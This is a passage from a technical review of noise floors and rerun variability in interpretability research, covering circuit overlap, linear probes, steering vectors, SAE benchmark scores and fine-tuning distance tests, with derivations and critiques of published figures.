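The two experiments varied different things. Each of the 40 runs used the same 50 images per class, and the seed changed only which images the method randomly deleted in each of its 1,000 draws. With 1,000 draws, the share that select a component has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points when it is near 95%, so only components very close to the threshold can enter or leave the circuit between runs. More draws would bring the overlap closer to 1 without any new data. An ordinary search that ranks neurons by their scores has no randomness, so its overlap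 on this test would be 1. An overlap of 0.973 means that 1,000 draws are enough to run the method reliably. It isn't a noise floor for new images, and comparing it with 0.561 would be a mistake.

The guarantee covers new data only to a limited extent. In the main vision experiments, it holds for one edit to a dataset of 50 images, while a fresh sample could replace all 50. In the language experiments, it holds for up to 59 edits to a dataset of 100 prompts, but this requires randomly deleting about 99% of the prompts in each run. That leaves one prompt per run on average, and more than a third of the runs have none. For vision, Anani and colleagues found that guarantees covering many edits reduced accuracy with 50 images per class but not with 1,000.

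In their closest test of new data, the team searched for each circuit again on images of a different kind, such as objects in unusual settings or blurred photographs. Certified circuits generally had a higher median overlap with the originals than ordinary circuits did, and varied less between classes. The exception was a collection of objects from outside ImageNet's categories, where both kinds of circuit varied widely. These results are better evidence than the 40 seeds that the method finds components that recur. But the test mixes sampling noise with a real change in the images, and the team compared the circuits at the sizes where certification helped accuracy most. Certifying circuits from two separate samples of ordinary ImageNet photographs would measure the noise floor directly.

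## Steering vectors and probes fitted again

Cosine similarity is enough to compare steering vectors or linear probes from two runs, so these should be the easiest learned objects to check. Researchers often measure a probe's accuracy across several seeds but seldom compare its direction, although two runs can reach the same accuracy with very different directions.

### What a rerun has to change

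A difference of means, as noted earlier, doesn't depend on the seed. A logistic-regression probe looks as if it should, because training usually starts from random weights. But with a weight penalty it doesn't, as long as training converges. For activations $x_i$ with labels $y_i = \pm 1$, the probe minimizes

$$L(w,b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i(w \cdot x_i + b)}\right) + \lambda \|w\|^2$$

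The first term is convex, and the penalty makes the whole function strictly convex in $w$, so it has one best direction and no other local minima. A rerun with a new seed would find the same direction and give a cosine of 1. Only new examples, reworded prompts or recomputed activations can change the direction.

Concept activation vectors are the directions of linear classifiers that separate examples of a concept from randomly chosen examples, so a rerun should redraw the random examples as well.

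Some probes depend on the seed. A probe with a hidden layer has many local optima, and the seed can affect which one training reaches. A linear probe can also vary if it has no weight penalty and training stops after a fixed number of steps. The activations usually have more dimensions than there are training examples, and every step of plain gradient descent is a weighted sum of the training activations. Training therefore never changes the part of the starting weights that is perpendicular to all those activations, so this part stays in the finished probe and differs between seeds. A weight penalty would shrink it towards zero.

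In *Encoded but Not Decoded*, Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) used linear probes to test whether language models represent who is supposed to leave in sentences such as "John promised Mary to leave". They trained the probes without a regularization penalty for 100 passes through the data. Across three seeds, the standard deviation of a model's best probe accuracy was at most 0.064, or about three of the 48 test items.

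This spread is small next to their largest result, in which a small Qwen model answered 25% of one kind of question correctly while a probe reached 90%. But it matters for their closest comparison. They report that the probe did at least as well as a readout through the model's own output layer in all seven models. For Gemma-4 E4B, both scored 0.604 in the run they tabulate, but the probe's average over three seeds was 0.569, which would put it below the readout. Resampling the test items gave 95% intervals 0.23 to 0.42 wide, so the choice of items adds at least as much uncertainty as the seed.

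### The noise floor of a difference of means

For steering vectors, the noise floor follows from a short calculation. Suppose a researcher has $n$ pairs of prompts, where one prompt in each pair shows the behaviour and the other doesn't. Subtracting the activations within pair $i$ gives a difference $\delta_i$, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. Write

$$\delta_i = \mu + \varepsilon_i$$

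where $\mu$ is the vector that unlimited data would give and $\varepsilon_i$ is the deviation of one pair, which averages to zero. Let $\sigma^2$ be the expected squared length of $\varepsilon_i$, and let $r = \sigma^2 / \|\mu\|^2$ be the ratio of noise to signal in a single pair.

Now take two independent samples of $n$ pairs, with steering vectors $s_A$ and $s_B$. Their noise is unrelated, so it contributes nothing to the expected dot product, which is $\|\mu\|^2$. It does make both vectors longer. Averaging over $n$ pairs divides the noise variance by $n$, so each vector has an expected squared length of $\|\mu\|^2 + \sigma^2/n$. Dividing one by the other gives

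$$\cos(s_A, s_B) \approx \frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\|\mu\|^2 + \sigma^2/n} = \frac{1}{1 + r/n}$$

This approximation replaces the dot product and the lengths with their expected values. It is accurate when the noise is spread over many dimensions and less accurate when a few directions contain most of it.

With $r = 20$, the expected cosine is 0.50 for 20 pairs, 0.83 for 100 and 0.93 for 250. Higher values require many more pairs, with $19r$ (380) needed to reach 0.95 and $99r$ (1,980) to reach 0.99.

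Each vector is closer to $\mu$, the vector that unlimited data would give, than the two vectors are to each other. Each vector's cosine with $\mu$ is the square root of the cosine between the two vectors, so if the two have a cosine of 0.50 with each other, each has a cosine of about 0.71 with $\mu$.

A researcher can estimate the floor without collecting more data by splitting the pairs into two separate halves and computing a vector from each. If the halves agree at cosine $c$, then two full-size samples should agree at about

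$$\frac{2c}{1 + c}$$

which is the same as the Spearman–Brown formula that psychologists use for the reliability of tests. With 250 pairs and $r = 20$, the halves would agree at 0.86, and the formula gives 0.93 for the full sample. The calculation costs almost nothing, because the activations are already there.

### Convergence on 36 datasets

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis, measures how much steering vectors vary with the sample of pairs used to compute them. It covers 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat, each with its own dataset of multiple-choice questions. For each behaviour, the author computed a reference vector from 500 pairs, then drew random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, 25 times for each size, and compared their vectors with the reference. On most datasets, the average cosine similarity was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95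 with 150. The author concluded that about 150 pairs are enough for most datasets and used 250 in the other experiments.

However, the subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference. The two vectors therefore share some of their noise, which makes them agree better than independent vectors would. If the reference uses $N$ pairs, the shared noise adds $\sigma^2/N$ to the expected dot product, and the formula becomes

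$$\cos(s_n, s_N) \approx \sqrt{\frac{1 + r/N}{1 + r/n}}$$

The table compares this with the agreement between independent samples.

| Pairs | Two independent samples, $r = 20$ | Subset and 500-pair reference, $r = 20$ | Subset and 500-pair reference, no signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.45 |
| 150 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.55 |
| 250 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.71 |

The last column is the chance level. Even if the two kinds of prompt didn't differ, a vector from 150 of the 500 pairs would have a cosine of about 0.55 with the reference, whereas two independent vectors would have a cosine near zero.

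Values of $r$ around 20 fit the thesis results quite well. A dataset that reaches exactly 0.95 with 150 pairs would have an $r$ of about 24. Two independent vectors from 150 pairs would then agree at 0.86, and two from 250 pairs at 0.91. These vectors are far more similar than expected by chance, but sampling alone can explain a difference of 0.05 or 0.1 in cosine between two of them.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, report higher agreement on the same model and behaviours. With 5 to 30 examples, their vectors varied so much that the variation hid any differences between types of prompt. With 200 to 500 examples, the vectors agreed at more than 0.99. If the samples were independent, agreement this high would require an $r$ of at most about 2 at 200 examples or 5 at 500, much lower than the thesis results suggest.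 They don't say whether their samples overlapped, but overlap could explain much of the gap, because two random samples of 400 from a pool of 500 would agree at 0.99 even with $r = 20$.

### Stable vectors that steer unreliably

A precisely estimated vector can still have the wrong effect on many inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were the first to report how often this happens, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They steered two chat models on 40 datasets and measured, for each question, how steering changed the model's preference for the answer that matches the behaviour. On several datasets, steering shifted this preference in the wrong direction for almost half of the questions.

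Braun and colleagues found the same problem with vectors computed from 250 examples. Depending on the type of prompt, the model's preference moved in the wrong direction on 29–43% of test questions. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. Any decrease in preference counts as a failure, however small, so some failures may be trivial. But the average effect in the worst datasets was close to zero or negative, so this way of counting doesn't fully explain the failures.

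The formula shows how both results can be true. With $r = 20$ and 250 pairs, two runs agree at 0.93, but the difference for one new pair has a cosine of only about 0.2 with the steering vector. More pairs bring the vector closer to the true average difference, but they don't make individual differences any closer to that average.

The thesis supports this explanation. Datasets whose individual differences pointed in similar directions were easier to steer and had fewer questions that moved the wrong way. The same was true of datasets where the two groups of activations overlapped less along the steering direction. The author also found that vectors for the more steerable behaviours converged faster. This partly repeats the first finding, because a low $r$ makes individual differences agree and their average settle quickly.

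Tan and colleagues also found that steering depended on the position of the desired answer, although they had balanced the positions in the training data. In some datasets steering worked better when the desired answer was option A, and in others when it was option B. For some datasets this bias explained a large part of the variation between questions. Larger samples wouldn't remove it, and it could be present even when the cosine between reruns is high.

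A vector's direction can also change while its steering effect stays nearly the same. Braun and colleagues built vectors from the same questions with seven types of prompt. Some prompts already contained the answer, some gave an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and some gave five examples of it. Vectors from different types had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, all below the agreement they reported for reruns with one type, so changing the prompt type altered the direction more than rerunning did. Yet the average steering effects were similar, and no type was consistently better than the others.

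The cosines are low partly because the activations were recorded at the answer if the prompt contained it, and otherwise at the last token before the answer. The model's computation differs between those two positions. A cosine of 0.3 between two published vectors for the same behaviour doesn't show that either is wrong, or that one would steer better.

### Vectors built from unstable edges

*CircuitSteer* is unusual in measuring agreement for both circuits and steering vectors in the same experiment. Between the two draws of examples described earlier, the circuits' edges overlapped by 0.77 for toxic text and 0.58 for sycophancy, while the steering vectors built from those circuits agreed at 0.90 and 0.97, respectively.

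Averaging explains only part of this stability. Each vector is the average of the decoder directions of the circuit's features at one layer. If all features were orthogonal and equally long, and two circuits of equal size shared a fraction $f$ of their features, the cosine between the two averages would be $f$. For toxic text, the feature overlap of 0.86 corresponds to a shared fraction of about 0.93, which is close to the measured cosine of 0.90. For sycophancy, the overlap of 0.62 corresponds to a shared fraction of about 0.77. The measured cosine of 0.97 is much higher, so the features that changed between draws probably pointed in similar directions.

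Two draws are very few, and a second experiment on the same model found lower agreement. It compared random redraws of the examples with the split used for the main results. The edge overlaps were only 0.43 for toxic text and 0.22 for sycophancy, and the cosines were 0.83 and 0.77. These redraws appear to be the same two as before, because their average steering effects are identical. If so, they agree with each other much better than either agrees with the original split. Averaged over all three pairs, the cosines would be about 0.85 for toxic text and 0.83 for sycophancy, a more realistic noise floor than 0.90 and 0.97.

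The steering effect was more stable than the vectors. For toxic text, it was 0.167 with the original examples and averaged 0.175 in the redraws. For sycophancy, the figures were 0.070 and 0.073.

But for sycophancy, the choice of contrasting examples can determine whether the method works at all. When the researchers kept the sycophantic examples and drew new contrasting examples from the same source, the new vectors' agreement with the originals was only 0.45, and the effect fell from 0.070 to 0.014. With ordinary web text as the contrast, the effect fell to zero. They attribute the failure on web text to its format, since the sycophancy examples are multiple-choice questions and web text isn't, but this doesn't explain the drop with new examples from the same source.

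### A refusal direction carried between models 500 times

A much larger set of reruns comes from Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*. They computed a refusal direction in one model as the difference of means between harmful and harmless instructions. Then they carried it to another model through a linear map, which predicts the second model's activations from the first's. They fitted the map on 5,400 ordinary questions plus 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts. Adding a working refusal direction to a model makes it refuse harmless requests, so they measured success as

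$$R = \frac{E_{\text{carried}} - E_0}{E_{\text{native}} - E_0}$$

Here $E$ is the refusal rate with the carried direction or the second model's own direction, and $E_0$ is the rate without steering. A value of 100% means the carried direction works as well as the model's own.

The experiment covered 100 pairs of models with five seeds each. Each seed drew new prompts for the direction and for the map, while the test prompts stayed the same. Over the 500 runs, the mean was 102%, the 5th percentile was 89%, and the minimum was 44%. The standard deviation across seeds for a given pair of models averaged 6 percentage points. Without the 32 extra prompts, the mean was 54%, so their benefit is far above the noise floor. Doubling the number of extra prompts raised the mean from 102% to 103%, which is well below the noise floor.

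Some of the runs are weak because of how the effect is measured. In six of the eight weakest, the second model was Llama-3.2-1B, whose own direction raises refusal by only about 50 points. With 64 test prompts, one extra refusal changes the refusal rate by 1.6 points and $R$ by about 3 points in that model, so a difference of two prompts would produce the typical spread of 6 points.

Reruns mattered much more for other results in the same study. Armstrong and colleagues also carried over a direction that picks the correct answer to science questions. With ten unlabelled questions added to the map, the average recovery was 14% for one seed and 65% for another. Depending on the seed, a single run could have led someone to conclude that ten questions don't help or to recommend the method. For a sentiment probe, adding more reviews sometimes made the results worse in the first seed, where the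 small samples happened to contain only positive reviews. The other seeds didn't show this pattern.

All these figures measure the directions' effects. The five refusal directions for a pair could point fairly different ways and still get similar scores, as the vectors from different prompt types did.

### Equal accuracy from different directions

The gap between performance and direction can be even larger for probes. For example, suppose two groups of two-dimensional activations each have a standard deviation of 1 along the first dimension and 0.1 along the second. Their true means differ by 1 along the first dimension and are equal along the second. A researcher has 100 examples from each group.

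The difference of means is stable here. Sampling error shifts it by about 0.14 along the first dimension and 0.014 along the second. It therefore nearly always points along the first dimension, and agreement between reruns is above 0.999.

Linear discriminant analysis, a classical way to fit a linear classifier, instead divides the difference along each dimension by that dimension's variance when the dimensions are uncorrelated, as they are here. The first weight is about 1/1 = 1. The second is typically 0.014/0.01 = 1.4 in size, with a random sign, although the groups don't truly differ in that dimension. The weight vectors from two reruns have an average cosine of only about 0.5.

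The probes' accuracy barely changes between fits. The best possible classifier gets 69.1% of new examples right, and a typical fitted one gets 69.0%. The activations vary so little along the second dimension that even a large weight there hardly affects any prediction. If only accuracy were reported, ten such probes would look the same even if their weights on that dimension were very different.

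Logistic regression estimates the same direction when the groups have this shape, so it has the same problem, although a weight penalty reduces it. This matters if the researcher wants to interpret the direction or steer with it. Adding the fitted direction to an activation would move the activation mostly along the second dimension, by many times the normal variation there, and the model may respond unpredictably to such unusual activations.

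Lu and colleagues compare their probes' accuracies across three seeds, but not the probes' directions. Comparing accuracies answers their question of whether a probe can recover the information, but it wouldn't support a claim that a model represents the concept along one particular direction. They could compute the cosines between the probes' directions using only the weights they already have.

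### A direction that depends on the wording

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) compares the directions of probes meant to detect whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. Like steering vectors, these probes are differences of means, in this case between prompts that announce a test and prompts that look like ordinary use.

Noël wrote six wordings that announce a test and six that suggest ordinary use, then combined them into 36 pairs around the same tasks. Two directions from the same pair, fitted on separate halves of the tasks, agreed at 0.9995, while directions from different pairs agreed at 0.375 on average across ten models.

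The first figure is high because the task is identical on both sides of each comparison and largely cancels out. A single task gave a direction with a cosine of 0.9925 to the direction from all tasks, which corresponds to an $r$ of about 0.015, compared with about 20 in the steering experiments. The direction is well known only for one choice of wording, though resampling tasks would make it look almost perfectly known. On prompts from an earlier study by Manek, in which the questions themselves varied, a direction from one item had a cosine of only 0.138.

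The wording also changes the conclusions. Two earlier studies disagreed about whether larger models are better at recognizing tests. Noël scored each of the 36 directions on four Qwen2.5 models by how well it separated test questions from real requests, then calculated the correlation between score and model size. Depending on the wording, the correlation ranged from −0.99 to +0.94. It was positive for 21 directions and negative for 15. Both earlier results fall within this range.

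A correlation over four models is normally too noisy to interpret. Noël addressed this by recalculating the trends on separate halves of the scoring questions. After a correction for the smaller samples, the trends for the same wordings correlated at 0.87 between the two halves, so most of the variation comes from the wording rather than the questions. Two other model families also gave both positive and negative correlations.

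Adding more questions would barely improve the reliability of the scores. Noël estimates how reliably they rank models, using a scale from 0 to 1 on which 0.8 is a common target. With one wording, the reliability is 0.018, and unlimited questions would raise it only to 0.021. Unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.54. Even if the real differences between models were as large as the published scores suggest, a study would need about nine wordings to reach 0.8.

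The exact figures depend on the 36 pairs that Noël chose, and someone who wrote more similar prompts would find less variation. Because wording is chosen rather than random, Méloux and colleagues' terms would make this a lack of robustness, not variance. But a researcher who picks one of many reasonable wordings without a reason to prefer it still gets an effectively arbitrary result. The noise floor from new tasks is right for a claim about one fixed prompt but far too low for a claim about whether a model recognizes tests in general.

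A high score might not reflect recognition of tests. Noël trained a simple classifier on the words in the scoring questions, without a language model, and it separated the two groups almost perfectly. Directions with randomly flipped signs, which should carry no information about testing, reached 70–116% of the published scores. The split-half agreement of 0.9995 does not measure this chance level.

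### The same probe on recomputed activations

Activations can differ slightly even when the probe, the model and the text stay the same, because batch size can change the order of additions. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured the effect on 768 probes for sentiment and spam detection in three language models. The probes were either logistic regressions or had one or three hidden layers. Khatri trained each probe on activations computed with a batch size of 4, then applied it to activations from other batch sizes and number formats.

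The effect was tiny for probes that read the end of the prompt. Accuracy never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points, or five of the 1,066 test sentences in the sentiment data, and only 0.076% of individual predictions changed. With 32-bit numbers, changing the batch size changed none of 201,960 predictions. The graphs of co-active features described earlier, by contrast, changed substantially on another type of GPU.

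The 16-bit formats are noisier, bfloat16 more so than float16. Bfloat16 stores three fewer bits of precision, so its rounding steps are eight times as large. Changing the batch size moved the activations by roughly 1% of their length in bfloat16, about eight times as far as in float16. The errors had no consistent direction, so they should mostly average out in a steering vector computed from many pairs. Differences between the examples are likely to matter much more.

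Predictions changed more often when the probes ran on text that the model had generated. By the twentieth generated token, 2.8% of predictions differed between two runs. Nearly all of these differences came from changes in the text itself. Rounding can reverse the order of two almost equally likely tokens, and the model then continues with a different sentence. In bfloat16, changing the batch size changed the twentieth token in 25% of cases. Where the text had diverged, 12.9% of predictions changed, compared with about 0.15% where the tokens matched at every position that Khatri recorded.

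Most of these changes did not show up in accuracy. At the twentieth token, accuracy changed by an average of 0.31 points, but nine times that share of predictions changed, because nearly as many became right as became wrong. A team that uses a probe to flag dangerous conversations should compare individual predictions between runs, since it would care which conversations the probe flags.

None of this measures how much a refitted probe would differ. Khatri repeated the whole procedure on the same stored activations with the same seed and got identical accuracies, but didn't train any probe with a second seed. So, as Khatri acknowledges, we can't tell whether a change of 0.47 points is larger or smaller than the change from retraining the probe. For the logistic-regression probes, the size of that change would also depend on how close early stopping came to the single best solution.

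## Judging a difference against reruns: benchmark scores and fine-tuning effects

Even with reruns, a researcher needs a rule for deciding when a difference is too large to be noise. Two studies from 2026 develop such rules, one for SAE benchmark scores and one for the effects of fine-tuning. The rules rest on different assumptions and can give very different answers from the same few runs.

### Five evaluations of one autoencoder

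*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) has become the standard suite of tests for comparing SAEs. Designers of new SAEs use it to show that their version beats the previous one, often by a small margin. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) measured how much the scores vary when the SAE stays the same. Chanin ran each of six evaluations five times, with different seeds, on one Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 features. The seed affected only the evaluation, for example by changing which examples were sampled or how probes were trained.

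The most stable tests include sae-probes, which checks whether a few features are enough to recognise a concept. For each of 113 datasets, it selects the $k$ most informative features, trains a logistic regression on them and records the accuracy. An older version, sparse probing, uses five datasets.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) is much noisier. It trains one probe for each of several related classes, such as professions. It then zeroes the $N$ SAE features whose removal most damages one of the probes, and measures how much more accuracy that probe loses than the others. A high score means the SAE keeps the classes in separate features.

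Spurious correlation removal (SCR) works like the profession-and-gender test that Brzozowski and Chung used for aligned training. As *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) explains, a score of 1 means deleting features restores all the accuracy lost to the misleading correlation, and 0 means it restores none.

| Test | Mean score | Standard deviation, five evaluations | Smallest reliable difference |
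|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 features removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 features removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 features removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 features removed | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

### The smallest reliable difference

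To calculate the last column, suppose a researcher evaluates two SAEs once each. If a single score has standard deviation $\sigma$, the difference between two independent scores has variance $2\sigma^2$, so its standard deviation is $\sigma\sqrt{2}$. If the noise is normal and the SAEs are equally good, the difference will exceed $1.96 \times \sigma\sqrt{2}$, or about $2.77\sigma$, in either direction only 5% of the time.

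Nobody knows $\sigma$, though. Five evaluations give an estimate $s$, which may be too small by chance. Student's t distribution allows for this by using a larger multiplier. With five evaluations there are four degrees of freedom, and 1.96 becomes 2.776:

$$|\Delta|^* = 2.776 \times s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

A gap of 0.03 between two SAEs is convincing on sae-probes with five features, where the threshold is 0.008, but not on TPP with 50 features removed, where the threshold is 0.083. The SAE that Chanin tested scored only 0.094 in that TPP setting, so a competitor would have to score almost twice as much to show a reliable improvement from one evaluation.

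The threshold limits false alarms, but it can miss real differences. If the true difference is exactly $3.93s$, the observed difference will fall below the threshold about half the time. To pass the threshold four times out of five, the true difference would have to be about $5.1s$, assuming $s$ is accurate. That is 0.010 for sae-probes and 0.11 for TPP.

With only five evaluations, $s$ is also a rough estimate of $\sigma$, and the 95% interval for $\sigma$ runs from $0.6s$ to $2.9s$. The noise also depends on the SAE. Chanin repeated the measurements on three more SAEs and describes the standard deviations as varying up to about twofold, but for TPP with 50 features they range from 0.003 to 0.025. Researchers using TPP should measure its noise on the SAEs they are studying instead of relying on the 0.083.

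Averaging several evaluations of each SAE lowers the threshold. With $S$ evaluations per SAE, it becomes

$$|\Delta|^*_S = t_{2S-2} \times s\sqrt{2/S}$$

where $t_{2S-2}$ is the 95% multiplier for $2S-2$ degrees of freedom. This gives $2.27s$ for three evaluations and $1.46s$ for five. (The paper quotes 1.6 and 1.0, which don't match its own formula.)

These thresholds can be used to judge results reported earlier. Gerasimov and colleagues built an SAE from pooled features on GPT-2 that gained 0.03 in explanation score and 0.01 in one-feature sparse probing, the accuracy at finding a concept with one feature. For the GPT-2 SAE that Chanin tested, the thresholds would be about 0.012 for explanation score and 0.024 for sparse probing. If the settings were similar, the gain in explanation score is too large to be evaluation noise, but the gain in sparse probing could easily be noise.

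But evaluation noise is only part of the noise in such a comparison. Retraining the same kind of SAE would give a different SAE with a different score, and five evaluations of one SAE can't measure that variation.

### Four variants, three training seeds

To include training noise, Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. A Matryoshka SAE is trained to reconstruct activations from the first part of its dictionary alone as well as from the whole, so smaller dictionaries are nested inside the large one. The variants differed only in how many nested sizes each training step used, from one to four. Chanin scored nine snapshots of every run, giving 108 scores for each of 34 metrics.

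Chanin then split the variance of each metric into three parts: differences between variants ($V_{\text{variant}}$), differences between seeds of the same variant ($V_{\text{seed}}$), and fluctuation between snapshots of one run ($V_{\text{snap}}$). The quantity of interest is

$$\text{share} = \frac{V_{\text{variant}}}{V_{\text{variant}} + V_{\text{seed}} + V_{\text{snap}}}$$

In simulations with pure noise, the share was above 0.20 in fewer than one in a thousand trials. Only seven of the 34 metrics had a share above 0.20, while twelve were between 0.10 and 0.20 and fifteen were below 0.10. Four of the seven are basic statistics, such as reconstruction error and the fraction of live features. The other three are sae-probes with one feature, sae-probes with five features, and one score from RAVEL. RAVEL tests whether features can change one fact about an entity, such as a city's country,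 without changing other facts.

Even this may be slightly generous, because the simulation treated all 108 scores as independent, while the nine snapshots of a run all come from the same starting weights. If the variants were equally good, the variance between their means would still be about a third of $V_{\text{seed}}$, because each mean averages three seeds. For the RAVEL score, variants account for 25% of the variance and seeds for 26%, so the variance between variants is about 2.9 times what chance predicts. This falls short of the ratio of 4.1 that a standard F-test with three runs per variant requires for significance at 5%. Both sae-probes scores pass this stricter test. For SCR with 20 features removed, variants account for 15% of the variance, which is not evidence of a difference because seeds account for 68% and would produce a variant share of about 23% by chance.

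On nine of the 34 metrics, a different variant scored best with each of the three seeds, so someone who trained each variant once would have picked a winner more or less at random. This count is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if the four variants were equally good, the same thing would happen 38% of the time, or on about 13 metrics. Chanin also gives this calculation and treats the nine metrics only as an illustration.

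Two of the reliable metrics also rank the variants differently. The variant with one nested size had lower reconstruction error in all three seeds, but the one with two did better on sae-probes with five features. Reruns can show that both differences are real, but they can't show which metric a designer should care about.

### Steady scores can still be wrong

A test could give the same score every time and still be a poor measure of SAE quality. To check for this, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on synthetic data with known features and added a perfect one built from those features. SCR at its standard setting ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the trained ones. On Gemma-2-2B, SCR and TPP scores with 500 features removed fell as training continued, which would imply that untrained SAEs are better.

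The steadier tests also miss some defects. When Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of an SAE, so that every feature wrote the wrong thing into the reconstruction, the scores for sparse probing, sae-probes and automated interpretability hardly changed, because these tests depend only on when features activate. An SAE with random weights, adjusted to have the same number of active features, scored 0.745 on sae-probes, against 0.881 for the real one, so the test's useful range is much narrower than 0.5 to 1.

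Neuronpedia's *SAEBench* page reports the influential result that Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of eight metrics. Two of the five are SCR and TPP, which Chanin recommends dropping. The result would then have less support, but it may still be right, because large differences between types of SAE are easier to detect than differences between variants of one type. When Chanin compared four SAEs of two very different designs, most metrics broadly agreed on the ranking.

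### Has fine-tuning changed the model more than a second run would?

The same problem arises when researchers compare a model before and after fine-tuning and attribute the changes to the fine-tuning method. They usually have only one fine-tuned copy, so some of the changes may be specific to that copy, and a second run of the same recipe would have changed something else.

Chen and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-1.7B by building a graph of which SAE features are active together. They ran 500 text passages through the model and recorded the features active on the last token at layers 14 and 22. For each pair of features, one from each layer, they multiplied the two activations and averaged over the passages. The 10,000 pairs with the highest averages became the edges. They defined the distance between two graphs as one minus their Jaccard overlap.

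The model was fine-tuned four times, with different seeds, on 900 examples of function calling, in which a model answers by calling a piece of software. The runs used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate given answers, and LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone. The fine-tuned models ended up 0.034–0.038 apart from each other and 0.057–0.061 from the original model. Two runs differed in about 170–190 of their 10,000 edges, and each differed from the original in about 290–320. An ordinary difference between runs is therefore more than half as large as the apparent effect of fine-tuning, but the effect clearly exceeds the noise floor.

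They also tested direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers, and a light form of reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Each method has its own rerun band, the range of distances between its runs.

| Fine-tuning | Runs in band | Distance between runs | Distance from the original | Outside the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT with LoRA | 4 | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.061 | 5 of 5, including an earlier run |
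| SFT with LoRA, Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 0.022–0.026 | 0.044–0.045 | 4 of 4 |
| SFT of all weights | 4 | 0.095–0.126 | 0.308–0.319 | 4 of 4 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 4 | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 | 1 of 4 |
| Light reinforcement learning | 5 | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 | 0 of 5 |

Each recipe needs its own band, as the row for SFT of all weights shows. Two reruns of that recipe are at least 0.095 apart, which is further than LoRA moved the model from its starting point. Judged by the LoRA band, the difference between those reruns would look like a very large effect.

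DPO is at the edge of its band. Three of the four runs were outside it after 12 training steps, one after 29 and three after 60, although the average distance from the original hardly changed. The result also depended on the measure. At 29 steps, Chen and colleagues found none of the four runs outside the band using CKA, but three outside it when they compared average feature activations.

The change from reinforcement learning stayed inside its band, even though the model had clearly learned the task, with accuracy on 100 held-out questions rising from 53% to about 89%. The band is probably too wide, because the runs differed in length and one used a different reward. A change shared by every run can also fall inside the band. All the runs start from the original model, so if each drifted in its own random direction, they could end up further from each other than from the original. A smaller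 shared change would then be hard to see.

### What four reruns can prove

The distance from the original model to the SFT runs is about 18 standard deviations above the mean distance between those runs, using the standard deviation of the between-run distances. If those distances were independent and normal, the p-value would be around $10^{-70}$, which is absurd for an experiment with four runs. The six distances aren't independent because they all come from the same four runs.

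Chen and colleagues derive a limit that makes no assumption about the shape of the noise. If fine-tuning does nothing beyond what rerunning it does, the original model is like one more run, so the original and the $k$ fine-tuned runs are $k+1$ interchangeable models. A model is the odd one out if it is farther from every other model than any two of the others are from each other. When all $k$ fine-tuned runs fall outside the band, the original is the odd one out.

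There can be only one odd one out. Suppose the original and run 1 both qualified, and consider run 2. Because the original is the odd one out, it must be further from run 2 than run 1 is. Because run 1 is also the odd one out, it must be further from run 2 than the original is. Both can't be true. Each of the $k+1$ models is equally likely to be the odd one out, so the chance that it is the original is at most

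$$p = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

With four reruns, the p-value therefore can't be lower than 0.20, however far outside the band the original is. Reaching 0.05 takes 19 reruns, with the original outside the band formed by all of them. Counting pairs instead of runs would make the evidence look stronger than it is. Four runs make six pairs, and counting the original as one more draw would suggest 1/7, or 0.14. With 20 runs, which make 190 pairs, the same mistake would give 1/191 instead of 1/21.

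Chen and colleagues later extended the SFT experiment to 20 runs. All 20 distances from the original (0.057–0.064) were greater than all 190 distances between pairs of runs (0.030–0.039), which gives a p-value of at most 0.048. Public models rarely allow this kind of test. The Tulu 3 models come with a checkpoint after each stage of training, but the closest they had to a rerun was a pair of reinforcement-learning runs that also differed in method. With only two runs, the lowest possible p-value is 1/3.

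Comparing two recipes takes fewer runs. Suppose $n_1$ runs of one recipe and $n_2$ of another are interchangeable, and measure how far each moved from the original. The chance that the two sets of distances don't overlap at all is at most

$$\frac{2\,n_1!\,n_2!}{(n_1+n_2)!}$$

After 29 steps, the four SFT runs had moved 0.057–0.061 and the four DPO runs 0.032–0.036, so the ranges do not overlap. There are 70 ways to divide eight runs into two labelled groups of four, and only two of them put all the larger distances in one group. The smallest possible p-value from a permutation test is therefore 2/70, or 0.029. With three runs each, it would be 0.10.

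This is good evidence that the two recipes differ, but it doesn't show why, since SFT used different training data from DPO and a learning rate ten times as high. Chen and colleagues also thought of this calculation only after seeing the results.

### Ranks or a normal distribution

Chanin's threshold can reach the 5% level with five evaluations because it assumes normally distributed noise, which lets the spread of a few scores determine how unlikely a large difference is. The limit of $1/(k+1)$ depends only on which model is the odd one out, not on the size of the gap.

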